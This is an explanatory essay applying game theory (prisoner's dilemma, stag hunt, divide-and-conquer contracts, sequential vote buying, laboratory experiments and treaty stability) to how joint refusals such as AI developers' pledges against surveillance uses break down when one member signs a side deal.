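# When one member of a joint refusal makes a private deal: theory, history and AI developers' safety pledges

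## What is a joint refusal, and what counts as a side agreement?

In a joint refusal, several parties decline the same practice or demand, by formal agreement or by parallel public statements. Examples include strikes, boycotts, international sanctions, and pledges in which rival companies each announce, in similar words, that they will not sell their product for a certain use. Anyone taking part is a member of the refusal. The opposed party is the buyer, government, employer, union or state whose demand the members decline.

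Suppose three AI developers, A, B and C, receive the same draft contract from a large buyer. One clause would let the buyer use their models for any lawful purpose. All three publicly reject the clause, saying it would permit mass surveillance. Two weeks later, C signs a version that keeps the clause but adds a sentence in which the buyer agrees to respect surveillance laws. C announces that it has kept its promise. A and B cannot agree on whether C has won a concession or given in.

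C has made a side agreement, which is an arrangement between one member and the opposed party that the other members did not negotiate. The definition depends only on who negotiated, so it applies whether or not C broke its word or left A and B worse off. A and B might even benefit, if they can use the new sentence as a precedent. The group's cohesion is how far A and B continue to refuse afterwards.

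### Four ways to depart

People use "breaking ranks" for at least four different acts. In a secret breach, C still says it refuses but secretly gives the buyer what it wants. In an open exit, C says that it no longer refuses. In a contested settlement, C signs a deal and says the terms are consistent with its promise, as in the example. In an agreed exemption, C first explains to A and B why it needs the deal, for example because it will go bankrupt without this customer, and signs with their consent. Any of these can involve a side agreement, but an open exit need not, because C might drop its pledge before anyone has offered it a contract.

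A secret breach is hard to detect. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, an essay on either-or choices, the economist Schelling (1973) pointed out that some choices, such as resigning in protest, are necessarily visible, while others, such as carrying a loaded gun, can be revealed or concealed. Whether someone has fouled a public pond may be impossible to show either way. This last case is a problem for honest members too, because a developer whose models run on a customer's classified network may have kept its promise but be unable to prove it.

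Once a secret breach comes to light, there is little to argue about. An open exit is just as clear, and so is an exemption, since the members may dispute whether granting it was wise but not whether they granted it. A contested settlement is harder to judge because every fact can be public and the members can still disagree about whether anyone has left. Joint promises tend to be short. "No mass surveillance," for example, does not settle whether a customer may buy location records from a data broker and run them through a model. The contract might forbid the practice explicitly, only point to laws that a legislature can change, or rely on technical controls that C operates, and A and B may think that only an outright ban keeps the promise. All three also have a stake in the answer. C would like both the revenue and the reputation of a refuser, and A and B, who compete with C, gain something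 if customers believe that only they kept the promise.

This has already happened among AI developers. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) presented a Pentagon contract as keeping the company's red lines, but Fortune (2026) reported that the chief executive of its rival Anthropic called the approach "safety theater". Besides losing goodwill, the members in such a dispute no longer agree on how many are still refusing, and whether it makes sense for the rest to continue often depends on that number.

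### Temptation and loss of confidence

Game theory has two standard explanations for why a member would sign a side agreement even if every member prefers that nobody does. They have different consequences for the remaining members.

The prisoner's dilemma is a story about a joint refusal. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can get only token sentences on a firearms charge. The prosecutor is the opposed party, and a confession in return for dropped charges is a side agreement.

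The table below replaces the suspects with two developers and uses the philosopher Skyrms's numbers for the game, from *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004). A's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher is better. The payoffs cover everything a developer cares about, including money, its principles and its staff's opinion of it.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B refuses | B signs |
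|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A signs | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B refuses, A gets 2 by refusing and 3 by signing. If B signs, A gets 0 by refusing and 1 by signing. So A does better to sign whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both sign and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by refusing. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome from which no player can do better by changing its own move alone, and the only one in this table is where both sign.

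The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Skyrms assigns a value of 4 to a share in the deer, 3 to a hare, and 0 to waiting for the deer alone.

| Stag hunt | B refuses | B signs |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A signs | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now A should refuse if B refuses and sign if B signs. Both refusing and both signing are Nash equilibria, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will refuse with probability *p*, refusing is worth 4*p* to A on average and signing is worth 3, so refusing is better for A only if A is more than 75 percent sure that B will refuse.

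Suppose A now learns that B has a deal. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's payoff from refusing falls from 2 to 0, but the news doesn't change what A should do, because signing was already its best move. B simply took the extra point. If A had been refusing until then, something not included in the payoff table was keeping it from signing. In the stag hunt, B gave up 4 for 3, which is sensible only if it doubted A, and now that B has signed, A should sign too. Even if nobody has signed, a rumour can be enough to make A do so. If A's confidence that B will refuse falls from 90 to 70 percent, the average value of refusing falls from 3.6 to 2.8, below the 3 that A can get for certain by signing.

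The remedies also differ. In the prisoner's dilemma the group has to change the payoffs, and in the table above any penalty on signing larger than 1 would be enough. In the stag hunt, reliable information about the others' intentions is enough. The Google and OpenAI employees who signed an open letter during the Pentagon dispute evidently had the stag hunt in mind. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the letter accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in".

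It is often unclear which table fits a real case. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for AI safety, classes races to build more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, but its designers assigned these labels without measuring the payoffs. The legal scholar Hyde, in *A Stag Hunt Account and Defense of Transnational Labour Standards*, treats a joint refusal of child labour by India, Pakistan and Bangladesh as a stag hunt, and adds that a country which defected would capture foreign investment linked to child labour. If that investment were worth more to the defector than the benefit of having every child in all three countries at school, the case would be a prisoner's dilemma. The classification therefore depends on how much a member gains by leaving alone, and the opposed party may set that amount. Raising the lone signer's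 payoff in the stag hunt table from 3 to 5 turns it into a prisoner's dilemma. Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009), in *Divide and Conquer*, examine how outsiders can use bribes, penalties and sabotaged communications to break up cooperation in both games.

Repetition, by contrast, can make it worthwhile to keep a joint refusal. Skyrms supposes that two players face the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with a 60 percent chance of another round after each one, which makes two and a half rounds on average. Each can either always sign, or refuse until the other signs and then sign ever after. Two players who follow the conditional rule get 2 a round, or 5 in all. A player who always signs against a conditional refuser gets 3 once and then 1 a round, or 4.5 in all, so breaking the refusal leaves that player worse off. But a conditional refuser who meets a constant signer gets only 1.5, less than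 the 2.5 that two constant signers each get. The result is a stag hunt, in which conditional refusal is the better choice only for a player who is more than two-thirds confident that the other will also follow that rule. The players still have to trust each other, but a player with enough trust now does better by refusing, which was not true in the one-off game.

Members can also have different payoffs. Suppose A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and B has those of the stag hunt. A signs whatever B does. B would refuse alongside a reliable partner, but B knows A's payoffs and so signs too, leaving both worse off than if they had both refused. One member with a strong enough temptation to sign can therefore undo a refusal among others who aren't tempted, provided they know about the temptation and their own refusal is only worthwhile if that member also refuses.

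Neither table describes members who would rather refuse alone than sign. Another member's deal is unwelcome to them, but it doesn't change their choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find something like this whole range in a single model, where two firms choose how fast to advance a technology that may cause a disaster ruinous to both. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt, and at high risk only restraint is. The model has just two firms and no buyer, so it is useful for understanding how the game changes with the stakes, but much less so for understanding any particular refusal.

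### How many exits a refusal can bear

With two developers, one signature was enough to make the refusal fail, but a larger group can sometimes lose several members and still succeed. The exit threshold is the number of members that must give way before the opposed party gets what it wants. A member is pivotal when its own choice decides whether the refusal succeeds.

For a buyer that needs only one supplier, the threshold is one. Every member is then pivotal, and each can defeat the refusal alone. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, called the general pattern the weakest-link rule: the group gets only as much as its least willing member provides. Such refusals become fragile quickly as they grow. If each member independently has a 90 percent chance of holding firm, three members all hold with a probability of about 73 percent and ten with a probability of about 35 percent.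 After the first exit nobody is pivotal any more. A and B can carry on out of principle, or because their staff and customers expect it, but they are no longer denying the buyer anything. (If a capable supplier was outside the group from the start, they never were.)

Some practices need several participants. If the buyer wants a system that will work only with the models of at least three out of five developers, the refusal survives one or two exits but ends with the third. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, model cooperation of this sort, where success takes fewer than the whole group. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how this affects members' incentives. In it, 25 people favour a proposal that needs 13 votes, and voting is a nuisance. Someone who knows that exactly twelve others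 will vote should vote. With any other number, their vote would be futile or unnecessary, and it is better to stay at home. Similarly, two exits could make the remaining three developers more determined to hold out, since each knows that the next departure ends the refusal. But this requires them to know how many have left. If members disagree about whether one developer's settlement counts as an exit, some will think that the refusal can survive another.

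A boycott usually loses force gradually with each exit, rather than all at once. If ten retailers each buy a tenth of a producer's output and all stop buying, each one that returns restores a tenth of the sales. If giving in would cost the producer as much as losing 65 percent of its sales, the boycott needs at least seven retailers to work, so the exit threshold is four. The producer may know this threshold, but the retailers almost certainly don't, so none of them can tell whether it is pivotal.

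The retailers' break-even point may differ from the producer's. Schelling used *k* for the smallest number of people who come out ahead by restraining themselves while everyone else carries on as before. A boycott may still be strong enough to move the producer after it has stopped being worthwhile for its remaining members. Schelling added that in some cases the number outside the group is what matters: if enough ships hunt whales without limit, no number of whalers will gain by restraining themselves.

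### Secret deals and reserved deals

When members can see one another's choices, they can adjust to them. A public deal shocks the others, but they know their new situation. A secret deal leaves A and B bearing the burden of a refusal that may have already failed. Even the possibility of a secret deal weakens a joint refusal, because A can no longer trust B's public refusal, and in a stag hunt a modest doubt is enough to make signing the safer choice. Fudenberg and Koh get a related result when they let firms hide new capabilities for a time. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Many commercial deals are half public, in that the parties announce a contract but publish only a few sentences of it, which makes a contested settlement likely.

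A deal may also be open to every member on the same terms or reserved for one. A reserved deal adds to the temptation to leave because it rewards leaving first or alone. An open deal reduces that reward, and the other members can inspect it and accept it together if they find that it honours the promise. OpenAI wrote that it had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to all AI developers. But an open deal also makes it easier for the others to follow, so it can end a refusal faster than a reserved one. An open deal can still reward leaving first, because a buyer who needs only one supplier can offer all three developers identical terms and buy only from the first to sign.

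## How can the opposed party break a refusal by paying only one member?

A deal offered to only one member tempts that member and can also change what the others expect. Divide and conquer means offering different terms to different members so that each expects the refusal to fail and settles for little. In Skyrms's stag hunt, A and B each get 4 if both refuse. A member that signs gets 3 whatever the other does, and a member that refuses alone gets nothing. If the buyer publicly offers only A a bonus of 1.1 for signing, A gets 4.1 by signing and at most 4 by refusing, so A signs. B can work this out and signs too, because refusing alone would leave it with nothing. The buyer gets both signatures with one small bonus, and B ends up with 3 and no bonus.

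Posner and colleagues treat "divide and conquer" as a loose name for several related mechanisms. The bribes, penalties and sabotaged communications they discuss all work with Skyrms's numbers. The bonus above is a bribe. A penalty of 1.1 on A for refusing has the same effect, since refusing is then worth at most 2.9, and the buyer never has to impose it if A gives in. Sabotaging communications lowers A's confidence that B will refuse, without changing the payoffs, and A keeps refusing only if that confidence stays above 75 percent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where keeping the refusal was worth 5 and breaking it 4.5, a single payment to A of slightly more than 0.5 is enough, and B then signs in every later round.

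Posner and colleagues don't assume breaking up cooperation is always bad. A cartel is a joint refusal to sell cheaply, and the public usually gains when a customer breaks it.

### Naked exclusion

Economists developed much of the theory for a refusal in which the members are customers and the opposed party is a monopolist that wants them to promise by contract not to buy from anyone else. In *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) asked when such contracts could be profitable if their only purpose was to keep a rival out, which is what "naked" means here.

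They were answering an argument that Director and Levi made in 1956. A customer who signs an exclusive contract gives up the lower prices that a rival would bring, and will want compensation. Monopoly pricing costs customers more than it earns the monopolist, because some sales that would have benefited both sides no longer happen. If each customer loses 14 and the monopolist earns 10 from each, it can't afford to compensate any of them. On this view, the exclusive contracts that customers sign must have some legitimate use.

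The argument works if each customer can bring in the rival alone. Suppose instead that there are 100 customers and the rival has to serve 15 of them to cover its costs. The monopolist then needs only 86 signatures. A customer who expects the other 99 to sign expects no rival to come, so loses nothing by signing. If every customer thinks this way, they all sign for little or no payment. Nobody signing is also an equilibrium, and every customer prefers it, so this is a coordination problem like the stag hunt.

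A monopolist that relies on each customer being pessimistic about whether the others will refuse may fail to exclude its rivals. Segal and Whinston showed in 2000 that it does not need this pessimism if it can offer some customers better terms than others. Landeo (2015) explains in *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust* that exclusion is then the only equilibrium, whereas a monopolist that must treat all customers alike may or may not succeed.

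*Naked exclusion in the lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2011) uses a version with two buyers. Each buyer gets 500 points if the rival enters and 165 if it doesn't, and the rival enters only if both buyers refuse to sign. The monopolist gets 50 if the rival enters and 500 if it stays out, less whatever it has paid the buyers. To be sure of a signature, it must pay a buyer more than 335. Paying both that much would cost over 670, but keeping the rival out is worth only 450. Because one signature is enough, the monopolist can pay one buyer 336 and the other nothing, and still profit. The first buyer ends up with 501, one point more than if both had refused, and the second with 165.

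Segal generalised the problem in 1999 and 2003 to contracts with externalities, in which one party's acceptance changes what the others' choices are worth to them. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, notes that Segal's two papers study the same model but reach very different schemes. The first assumes that the parties settle on the equilibrium that is best for the side making the offers, and the second assumes they settle on the worst. Divide and conquer belongs to the second case, because the opposed party pays at least one member enough to accept even if the others refuse, and so does not rely on the parties settling on an equilibrium that favours it.

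Lawsuits can work the same way. Spier and Che (2008), in *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement*, model one defendant facing many plaintiffs when going to court has a fixed cost. For example, two plaintiffs might each have a claim worth 10, with a trial that costs 12 whether one or both of them sue. Together they would gain 8, or 4 each, but either one alone would lose 2 and so would drop the case. If the defendant offers the first plaintiff 4.1, that plaintiff does better by settling, whatever the other does. The second plaintiff's claim is then not worth pursuing, so that plaintiff will settle for almost nothing. Spier and Che find that plaintiffs lose more when there are more of them and when the offers come one after another, but can recover some of the value through transfers among themselves, voting rules, or promises to reject discriminatory offers.

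### Three members, worked backwards

When offers come in sequence, the opposed party may not have to compensate even one member in full. Suppose A, B and C have jointly refused. If two of them sign, the refusal fails and all three lose 10, whether or not they signed. The opposed party approaches them in that order, makes its offers in public and pays on signature. Nobody can commit in advance to a later choice, and the opposed party cannot return to a member that has refused. Solving such a game starts with the last decision.

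Suppose the opposed party gains 15 from breaking the refusal. If exactly one of A and B has signed by the time the opposed party reaches C, C's choice decides whether the refusal breaks, and C will want 10. The opposed party will pay, because 15 is more than 10 and it can't get back what it spent earlier.

If A has signed, B knows that refusing would only lead the opposed party to buy C. B loses 10 either way, so B will accept even a tiny payment. If A has refused, the opposed party needs both B and C. Either could save the refusal, so each wants 10, and the opposed party gives up because 20 is more than it would gain.

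That makes A the pivotal member, since the refusal survives if A refuses and fails if A signs. A therefore asks for 10 and gets it. B then signs for almost nothing, and C gets no offer. Together the members lose 30 and receive 10, all of which goes to A.

The members do even worse if the gain is 25. If A turns down its offer, the opposed party can now pay B and C 10 each and come out 5 ahead. A cannot save the refusal, so it accepts a payment of almost nothing, and B does the same for the reason already given. The opposed party breaks the refusal at almost no expense and never spends the 20, because everyone knows that it would if A turned down the offer.

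If the opposed party stands to gain less than 10, it would not pay even the last decisive member's price. Both B and A then know that refusing will work, so neither will sign for a sum the opposed party is willing to pay.

If one signature is enough, the opposed party also avoids paying 10. If nobody has signed when it reaches C, the last member, C would sell for 10, and the opposed party would pay that whenever its gain is larger. B therefore can't save the refusal by declining, and neither can A, so the first member approached signs for almost nothing.

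| Gain to the opposed party | Two signatures needed | One signature needed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | The refusal holds | The refusal holds |
| Between 10 and 20 | A gets 10, B almost nothing, C nothing | A gets almost nothing, B and C nothing |
| Above 20 | A and B get almost nothing, C nothing | A gets almost nothing, B and C nothing |

The price of breaking the refusal falls as the opposed party's gain from breaking it rises, so that party benefits from showing how badly it wants the result and how much it could spend. Someone buying a house, by contrast, tries not to look too keen, because the seller would raise the price.

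*Sequential Vote Buying* (Chen and Zápal, 2021) analyses the same structure, with a political leader who needs a certain number of votes from a committee that opposes a policy. Chen and Zápal borrow two terms from earlier work by Genicot and Ray: the temptation phase, when the leader pays members in full, and the exploitation phase that follows, when votes are nearly free.

Chen and Zápal also show that the timing of payment matters. Suppose that in the example with a gain of 15, the opposed party only promises to pay A if the refusal fails. After promising A 10, it can't profitably promise C another 10, because it would owe 20 for a gain of 15. B knows this, sees that refusing would work, and asks for 10 as well, so the refusal holds. With promises of this kind, they find, the opposed party succeeds only if its gain exceeds the combined losses of the members whose votes would be cheapest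 to compensate, which here total 20. Money paid up front works better because the opposed party no longer counts it when deciding whether to go on, so a signing bonus is more dangerous to a refusal than a fee payable on success.

A low price is also poor evidence of how strongly the member objected. In the example with a gain of 25, A loses 10 and signs for almost nothing. Chen and Zápal warn against inferring weak opposition from cheap votes, and offer their model as an explanation of the Tullock paradox, the observation that special interests buy political favours for far less than they are worth to them. Similarly, a company that gives up a public commitment for a small contract may have cared little about it, or may have thought that holding out was pointless.

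Larger groups can be just as cheap to break. In an example from Rasmusen and colleagues, a monopolist approaches 100 customers in turn and needs 90 to sign to keep the rival out. Each customer loses 14 from monopoly pricing, and the monopolist earns 10 from each. Paying 90 customers in full would cost 1,260 for a gain of 1,000. Instead, the monopolist pays 70 customers 14 each, a total of 980, and signs up the rest for nothing. It can do this because it needs only 20 of the remaining 30, and would be willing to pay those 20 a total of 280 to secure the 300 that all 30 are worth.

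Segal and Whinston later corrected part of the 1991 analysis, and Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), in a reply also titled *Naked Exclusion*, thanked them for the improvement. Carrying the reasoning back to the first customer reduces the price in this example to almost nothing. Suppose nine customers have already refused, and the monopolist can withstand only one more refusal. It would still profit by paying 66 customers 14 each (924 in total), because the others it needs would then sign for nothing. So no single early refusal can stop the plan, and even the first customer has no reason to hold out.

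Rasmusen and colleagues stress in the reply that exclusion is profitable only under limited conditions and that such contracts are normally too expensive. The three-member example has the same limit, because the refusal holds when the opposed party's gain is smaller than one member's loss.

### Which member comes first

The members so far have been identical. Suppose instead that A would lose 5, B 10 and C 20 if the refusal failed, that one signature is enough to break it, and that the opposed party makes all its offers at once. It can pay A slightly more than 5, instead of paying C slightly more than 20, and signing is then A's best choice whatever the others do. Because A's signature breaks the refusal, B and C gain nothing by holding out.

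Chan proves a general result of this kind for weighted potential games. In these games, when one member changes its action, its payoff changes by its weight multiplied by the change in a single function shared by all members. In the example, the function records whether the refusal has failed, and the weights are 5, 10 and 20. Chan shows that the opposed party should rank members from lowest weight to highest. It then makes signing worthwhile for the first member whatever the others do, for the second given that the first has signed, and so on. Where the members' actions produce a public good, which benefits all of them whether or not they contributed, the ranking depends only on how much each member values the good, not on how much each contributes.

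This scheme is best under a range of assumptions about which equilibrium the members will reach, if the opposed party is pessimistic enough. The offers all go out together, and the ranking describes the order in which members can reason their way to signing. The proof also requires that one member's signing always makes signing more attractive to another, or always makes it less attractive. The example with two signatures breaks this condition, because after one member has signed, a second signature harms whoever gives it, but after two have signed, a third does no harm.

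When the opposed party actually approaches members one at a time, it may want the opposite order. In an example with the same losses of 5, 10 and 20, the refusal fails only if two members sign, and the opposed party gains 18 if it fails. If the opposed party starts with A and A refuses, it would need both B and C, who together cost 30, more than the gain. A is therefore pivotal and must be paid 5. But if it starts with C, who has the most to lose, and C refuses, it can still buy A and B for 15. Since refusing would achieve nothing, C signs for almost nothing. A then does the same, because the opposed party could otherwise buy B for 10.

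Chen and Zápal find that this pattern holds in general, and they connect it with evidence that US lobbyists often approach legislators who strongly disagree with them. In this example, the firmest member signs first, and for little, because the others were easier to buy. An outsider might wrongly conclude that its principles were for show.

They also find that a leader has the most trouble with groups whose members all object about equally, and with groups divided into one uniform bloc that objects strongly and another that doesn't object.

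### What happened in the laboratory

Experiments have tested the theory mostly with one seller and two buyers, and the results support only parts of it. Boone and colleagues ran theirs in Copenhagen in 2010 with 198 students, using the payoffs of 500 and 165 given above. Each student took part in one of four treatments and stayed a seller or a buyer for twenty rounds, with new partners drawn each round from a group of nine. In one treatment the seller had to make both buyers the same offer, and in another the seller could make them different offers at the same time. In the other two, the seller approached the buyers one after the other. The second buyer always learned whether the first had signed, but learned the size of the first offer in only one of these two treatments.

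| Treatment | Rounds in which a buyer signed and kept the rival out | Average total payment when this happened | Predicted payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both | 53% | 286 | 0 to 450 |
| Different offers, made together | 59% | 254 | 0 to 336 |
| In sequence, first offer public | 81% | 248 | 0 or 1 |
| In sequence, size of first offer secret | 74% | 261 | 0 or 1 |

In theory, the seller should have succeeded every time in the last three treatments. Being free to treat the buyers differently made no significant difference by itself, but approaching them in sequence did. Hiding the size of the first offer had no significant further effect.

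The larger surprise is that first buyers hardly ever accepted 35 points or less. The first buyer in a sequence should accept one point or less, because refusing only sends the seller to the second buyer with an irresistible offer. Sellers seem to have expected low offers to fail, since their first offers averaged 182 points in one version and 186 in the other. Boone and colleagues compare this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. People regularly reject small shares in that game. Boone and colleagues add that if the seller and each buyer split the surplus from their deal equally, the first offer would be 196 points, close to what sellers offered.

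The prediction for the second buyer was much more accurate. Once the first had signed, over 96 percent of offers to the second were 35 points or less, and the average was below 6. If the first had refused, most sellers offered the second more than 335 points, but buyers turned down between a quarter and a third of these offers. Accepted offers at this stage averaged about 350 points, so a buyer who refused an offer of that size gave up roughly 15 points and saved the other buyer 335. The theory doesn't account for these refusals, and the data don't show whether they came from loyalty to the other buyer or annoyance with the seller.

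Sellers who made simultaneous offers earned less when they used the textbook strategy of offering one buyer more than 335 points and the other very little. Only 27 percent of their pairs of offers fit this pattern, and those pairs earned the seller 119 points on average, compared with 183 for all others. A seller who pays one buyer 336 points can keep at most 164. A seller who makes two moderate offers risks a joint refusal, but often gets a signature for much less.

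In earlier sessions, Boone and colleagues had the same students play the equal-offers game before the sequential one. Approaching buyers in sequence then raised the seller's success rate only if the size of the first offer was secret. They suggest that buyers who had done fairly well in the first game expected to do so again. This is weak evidence, because they regard their later experiment as superseding these sessions. But it may mean that a group with some experience of refusing together is harder to split.

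Whether buyers can talk to each other also matters. In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) let some pairs of buyers exchange non-binding messages before deciding. When the seller had to treat both buyers alike, messages reduced the rate of exclusion and led sellers to offer more. When the seller could treat them differently, it responded to communication with more divide-and-conquer offers, and exclusion was more likely than under equal treatment. Boone and colleagues note that without messages, the freedom to discriminate made no such difference in Landeo and Spier's data. One possible explanation is that buyers who can't talk often fail to coordinate anyway, so a divisive offer adds little. Once they can talk, equal offers may become much less effective, which gives the seller a reason to pay to divide them.

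Landeo and Spier also compared offers chosen by a human seller with matched offers delivered by a computer. Buyers signed more often when a person had made the offer. Landeo suggests that buyers want to return the favour when someone chooses to make them an offer that looks fair. In a follow-up published in 2012, Landeo and Spier added a fourth player, who could send messages to the buyers and stood to gain if both refused. These messages also reduced exclusion.

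Smith's 2011 experiment, which Landeo describes in the same review, used only equal offers and varied the number of buyers and the share whose signatures the seller needed. The number of buyers had no significant effect. Exclusion was less common when the seller needed a larger share of buyers to sign, which fits the theory's emphasis on the exit threshold. It was also less common when buyers could communicate.

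The participants were anonymous students playing for modest sums (about 19 euros each in Copenhagen), and most of the refusals had only two members. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how people reason when someone tries to divide them than about how much a government or a large customer would have to pay. They show fairly consistently that a member who holds out after another has signed can expect to be offered almost nothing, but that the first member to sign usually wants more than a token payment.

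### Where real refusals differ

Some members won't sign at any price. Suppose everyone knows that A is one of them. If two signatures are needed, the opposed party has to pay both B and C 10 each. If it stands to gain only 15, it now gives up. If it stands to gain 25, it has to pay 20 instead of almost nothing. One such member can thus protect the others or at least raise their price. But if one signature is enough, the opposed party leaves A alone and gets B's signature for almost nothing.

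A milder attachment to the refusal can also raise the amount the opposed party must pay. Suppose that each member that signs loses 3 in goodwill among its staff, in addition to the 10 that it loses if the refusal fails. A decisive member now wants 13. Two such members would want 26, which is more than the opposed party's gain of 25, so A's refusal would save the group. The opposed party must therefore pay A 13 and B 3, or 16 in all, when without the loss of goodwill it would have paid almost nothing. Many organisations that make public pledges would probably suffer some loss of this kind by signing, so the basic model, which leaves it out, will underestimate the payment needed to persuade them.

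The sums also depend on everyone knowing the opposed party's gain. If A thinks that 15 and 25 are equally likely, and the offer doesn't reveal which is true, then refusing has an even chance of saving the group, and A will sign for 5. A would get 10 if it knew the gain was 15, but almost nothing if it knew the gain was 25. An opposed party with a modest gain therefore profits from exaggerating it. Members have good reason to distrust such claims, but a member that refuses because it disbelieves a true one gets nothing if the opposed party goes on to buy the other two.

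The possibility of a hidden deal damages trust among members, as in the stag hunt, but secrecy can also hinder the opposed party, because divide and conquer depends on members seeing that someone has been paid. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2016), in *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, show that the strategy fails when buyers can't observe one another's offers and hold certain plausible beliefs about them, such as that an unexpected offer to one buyer doesn't mean the others' offers have changed. If B believed A had been paid, B would sign for very little, and the seller would no longer need to pay A. B can foresee this, and so has no reason to believe A was paid. Exclusion remains possible in their model, but only if the buyers fail to coordinate. In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2008) also found that secret offers made exclusion harder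 to achieve profitably.

Only the amount was secret in the Copenhagen experiment. Second buyers always knew whether the first had signed, which may be why secrecy mattered so little. A company that announces a government contract without publishing the price puts its rivals in a similar position. They know it has signed, which is enough to make their own refusal look less useful.

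## Do the other members follow the one that leaves?

Once one member has signed, whether the others follow or keep refusing depends largely on whether that exit makes signing more or less attractive to them. In a long-running refusal, the members can influence this in advance by making it known that if anyone signs, the others will too.

### The threat to follow

Suppose in each round a member gets C if everyone refuses, and D if it is the first to leave. Once someone has left, the refusal collapses and everyone gets P a round. The opposed party also pays the first member to leave a one-time sum of *b*. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a member gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is lower for a member that needs money now or thinks the dispute will end soon.

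Staying is worth C/(1 − δ) in total. Leaving is worth D + *b* now and P in every later round, which comes to D + *b* + δP/(1 − δ). Staying is at least as good if

δ ≥ (D + *b* − C) / (D + *b* − P).

With C = 3, D = 4, P = 1 and no payment, the discount factor must be at least 1/3. A payment of 3 raises that minimum to 2/3. The same formula applies to Skyrms's repeated game, where C = 2, D = 3 and P = 1 give a minimum of 1/2, which a 60 percent chance of another round exceeds.

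The more patient a member is, the larger the payment needed to make it leave, but a large enough payment always works. In this example, a member with a discount factor of 0.5 will leave for any single payment above 1, and one with a discount factor of 0.9 will leave for any above 17. If the opposed party pays in every round, as it might through a renewable contract, anything above 2 a round is enough however patient the member is, because the payment exceeds the difference between C and P.

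The threat protects the refusal only until someone leaves. If a member signs anyway, because it was short of money or misjudged the others, the rest are supposed to sign as well, even if they would still do better by refusing together. That gives them a reason not to carry out the threat, and if everyone expects them not to, it deters nobody. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, raise a similar doubt about treaties. Patient countries can sustain a large treaty if each believes that its own departure would lead to a much smaller one, but it may be implausible that the other countries would react that way.

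The members also have to agree that someone has left. Hadfield and Weingast argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that, without a central authority, people can enforce rules by withdrawing cooperation from offenders, but only if everyone shares a standard for what deserves punishment. A contested settlement is a problem because A may think C has broken the promise and carry out the threat, while B thinks C has kept it and carries on as before.

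Members can instead keep refusing and punish the leaver over something else. Schneider and Slantchev give an example from the dispute over genetically modified crops in *Abiding by the Vote*. Egypt at first supported a US complaint at the World Trade Organization against European restrictions. When Egypt withdrew its support, the United States pulled out of free trade talks with it. This kind of punishment leaves the original campaign intact, but it requires a member that controls something the leaver wants.

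### Groups that stop shrinking

Some groups can last without any threats. Economists identify them by checking whether a group is internally stable, meaning no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable, meaning no outsider would gain by joining. Karp and Sakamoto trace this test to work by d'Aspremont and co-authors in 1983. Barrett was among those who applied it to environmental treaties, in 1994.

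One of Karp and Sakamoto's examples shows why the stable group is often small. Each country suffers from everyone's pollution, and each further cut costs it more than the last. Suppose every unit of pollution does 1 unit of harm to each country, and a cut of *x* units costs the country that makes it *x*²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. In a treaty with *m* members, each cuts *m* units, because every unit cut benefits *m* members. Compared with having no treaty, a member gains (*m* − 1)²/2. An outsider gains more, *m*(*m* − 1), because it benefits from the members' deeper cuts without deepening its own.

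| Members in the treaty | Gain to each member | Gain to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 72 |

In a treaty of four or more countries, each member would do better by leaving. In a treaty of three, a member does equally well by staying or leaving, and Karp and Sakamoto assume that an indifferent country joins. The stable size is therefore three, whether the world contains ten countries or a hundred. Early researchers on treaties, including Barrett, concluded that large and effective agreements don't emerge, especially where the potential gains from cooperation are large. Karp and Sakamoto object that this link with the size of the gains depends on the formulas chosen.

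The same table shows why one member's exit need not lead all the others to leave. The benefit of leaving is 31.5 in a treaty with ten members, 4 with five, 1.5 with four and zero with three. Each departure makes the next less tempting, so a treaty of ten would lose seven members and keep the other three. If one of those three left, an outsider would be willing to take its place.

In Karp and Sakamoto's other example, countries either pollute fully or not at all. The stable group is the smallest one that gains from restraint, a number Schelling called *k*. If *k* is four, a group of four holds together because any departure would end the treaty, unless another country replaced the one that left. In a group of five, one member could leave without ending the treaty, and would.

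Threats can hold together a larger group than this test allows. Suppose all ten countries in the table have joined, and each expects any departure to shrink the treaty to three members chosen at random. A country that leaves gains 72 once and then averages 4.8 a round, because it has a 30 percent chance of being one of the three members, who gain 2 each, and otherwise gains 6 as an outsider. With C = 40.5, D = 72 and P = 4.8, the earlier formula gives a bar of about 0.47, which a moderately patient country would clear.

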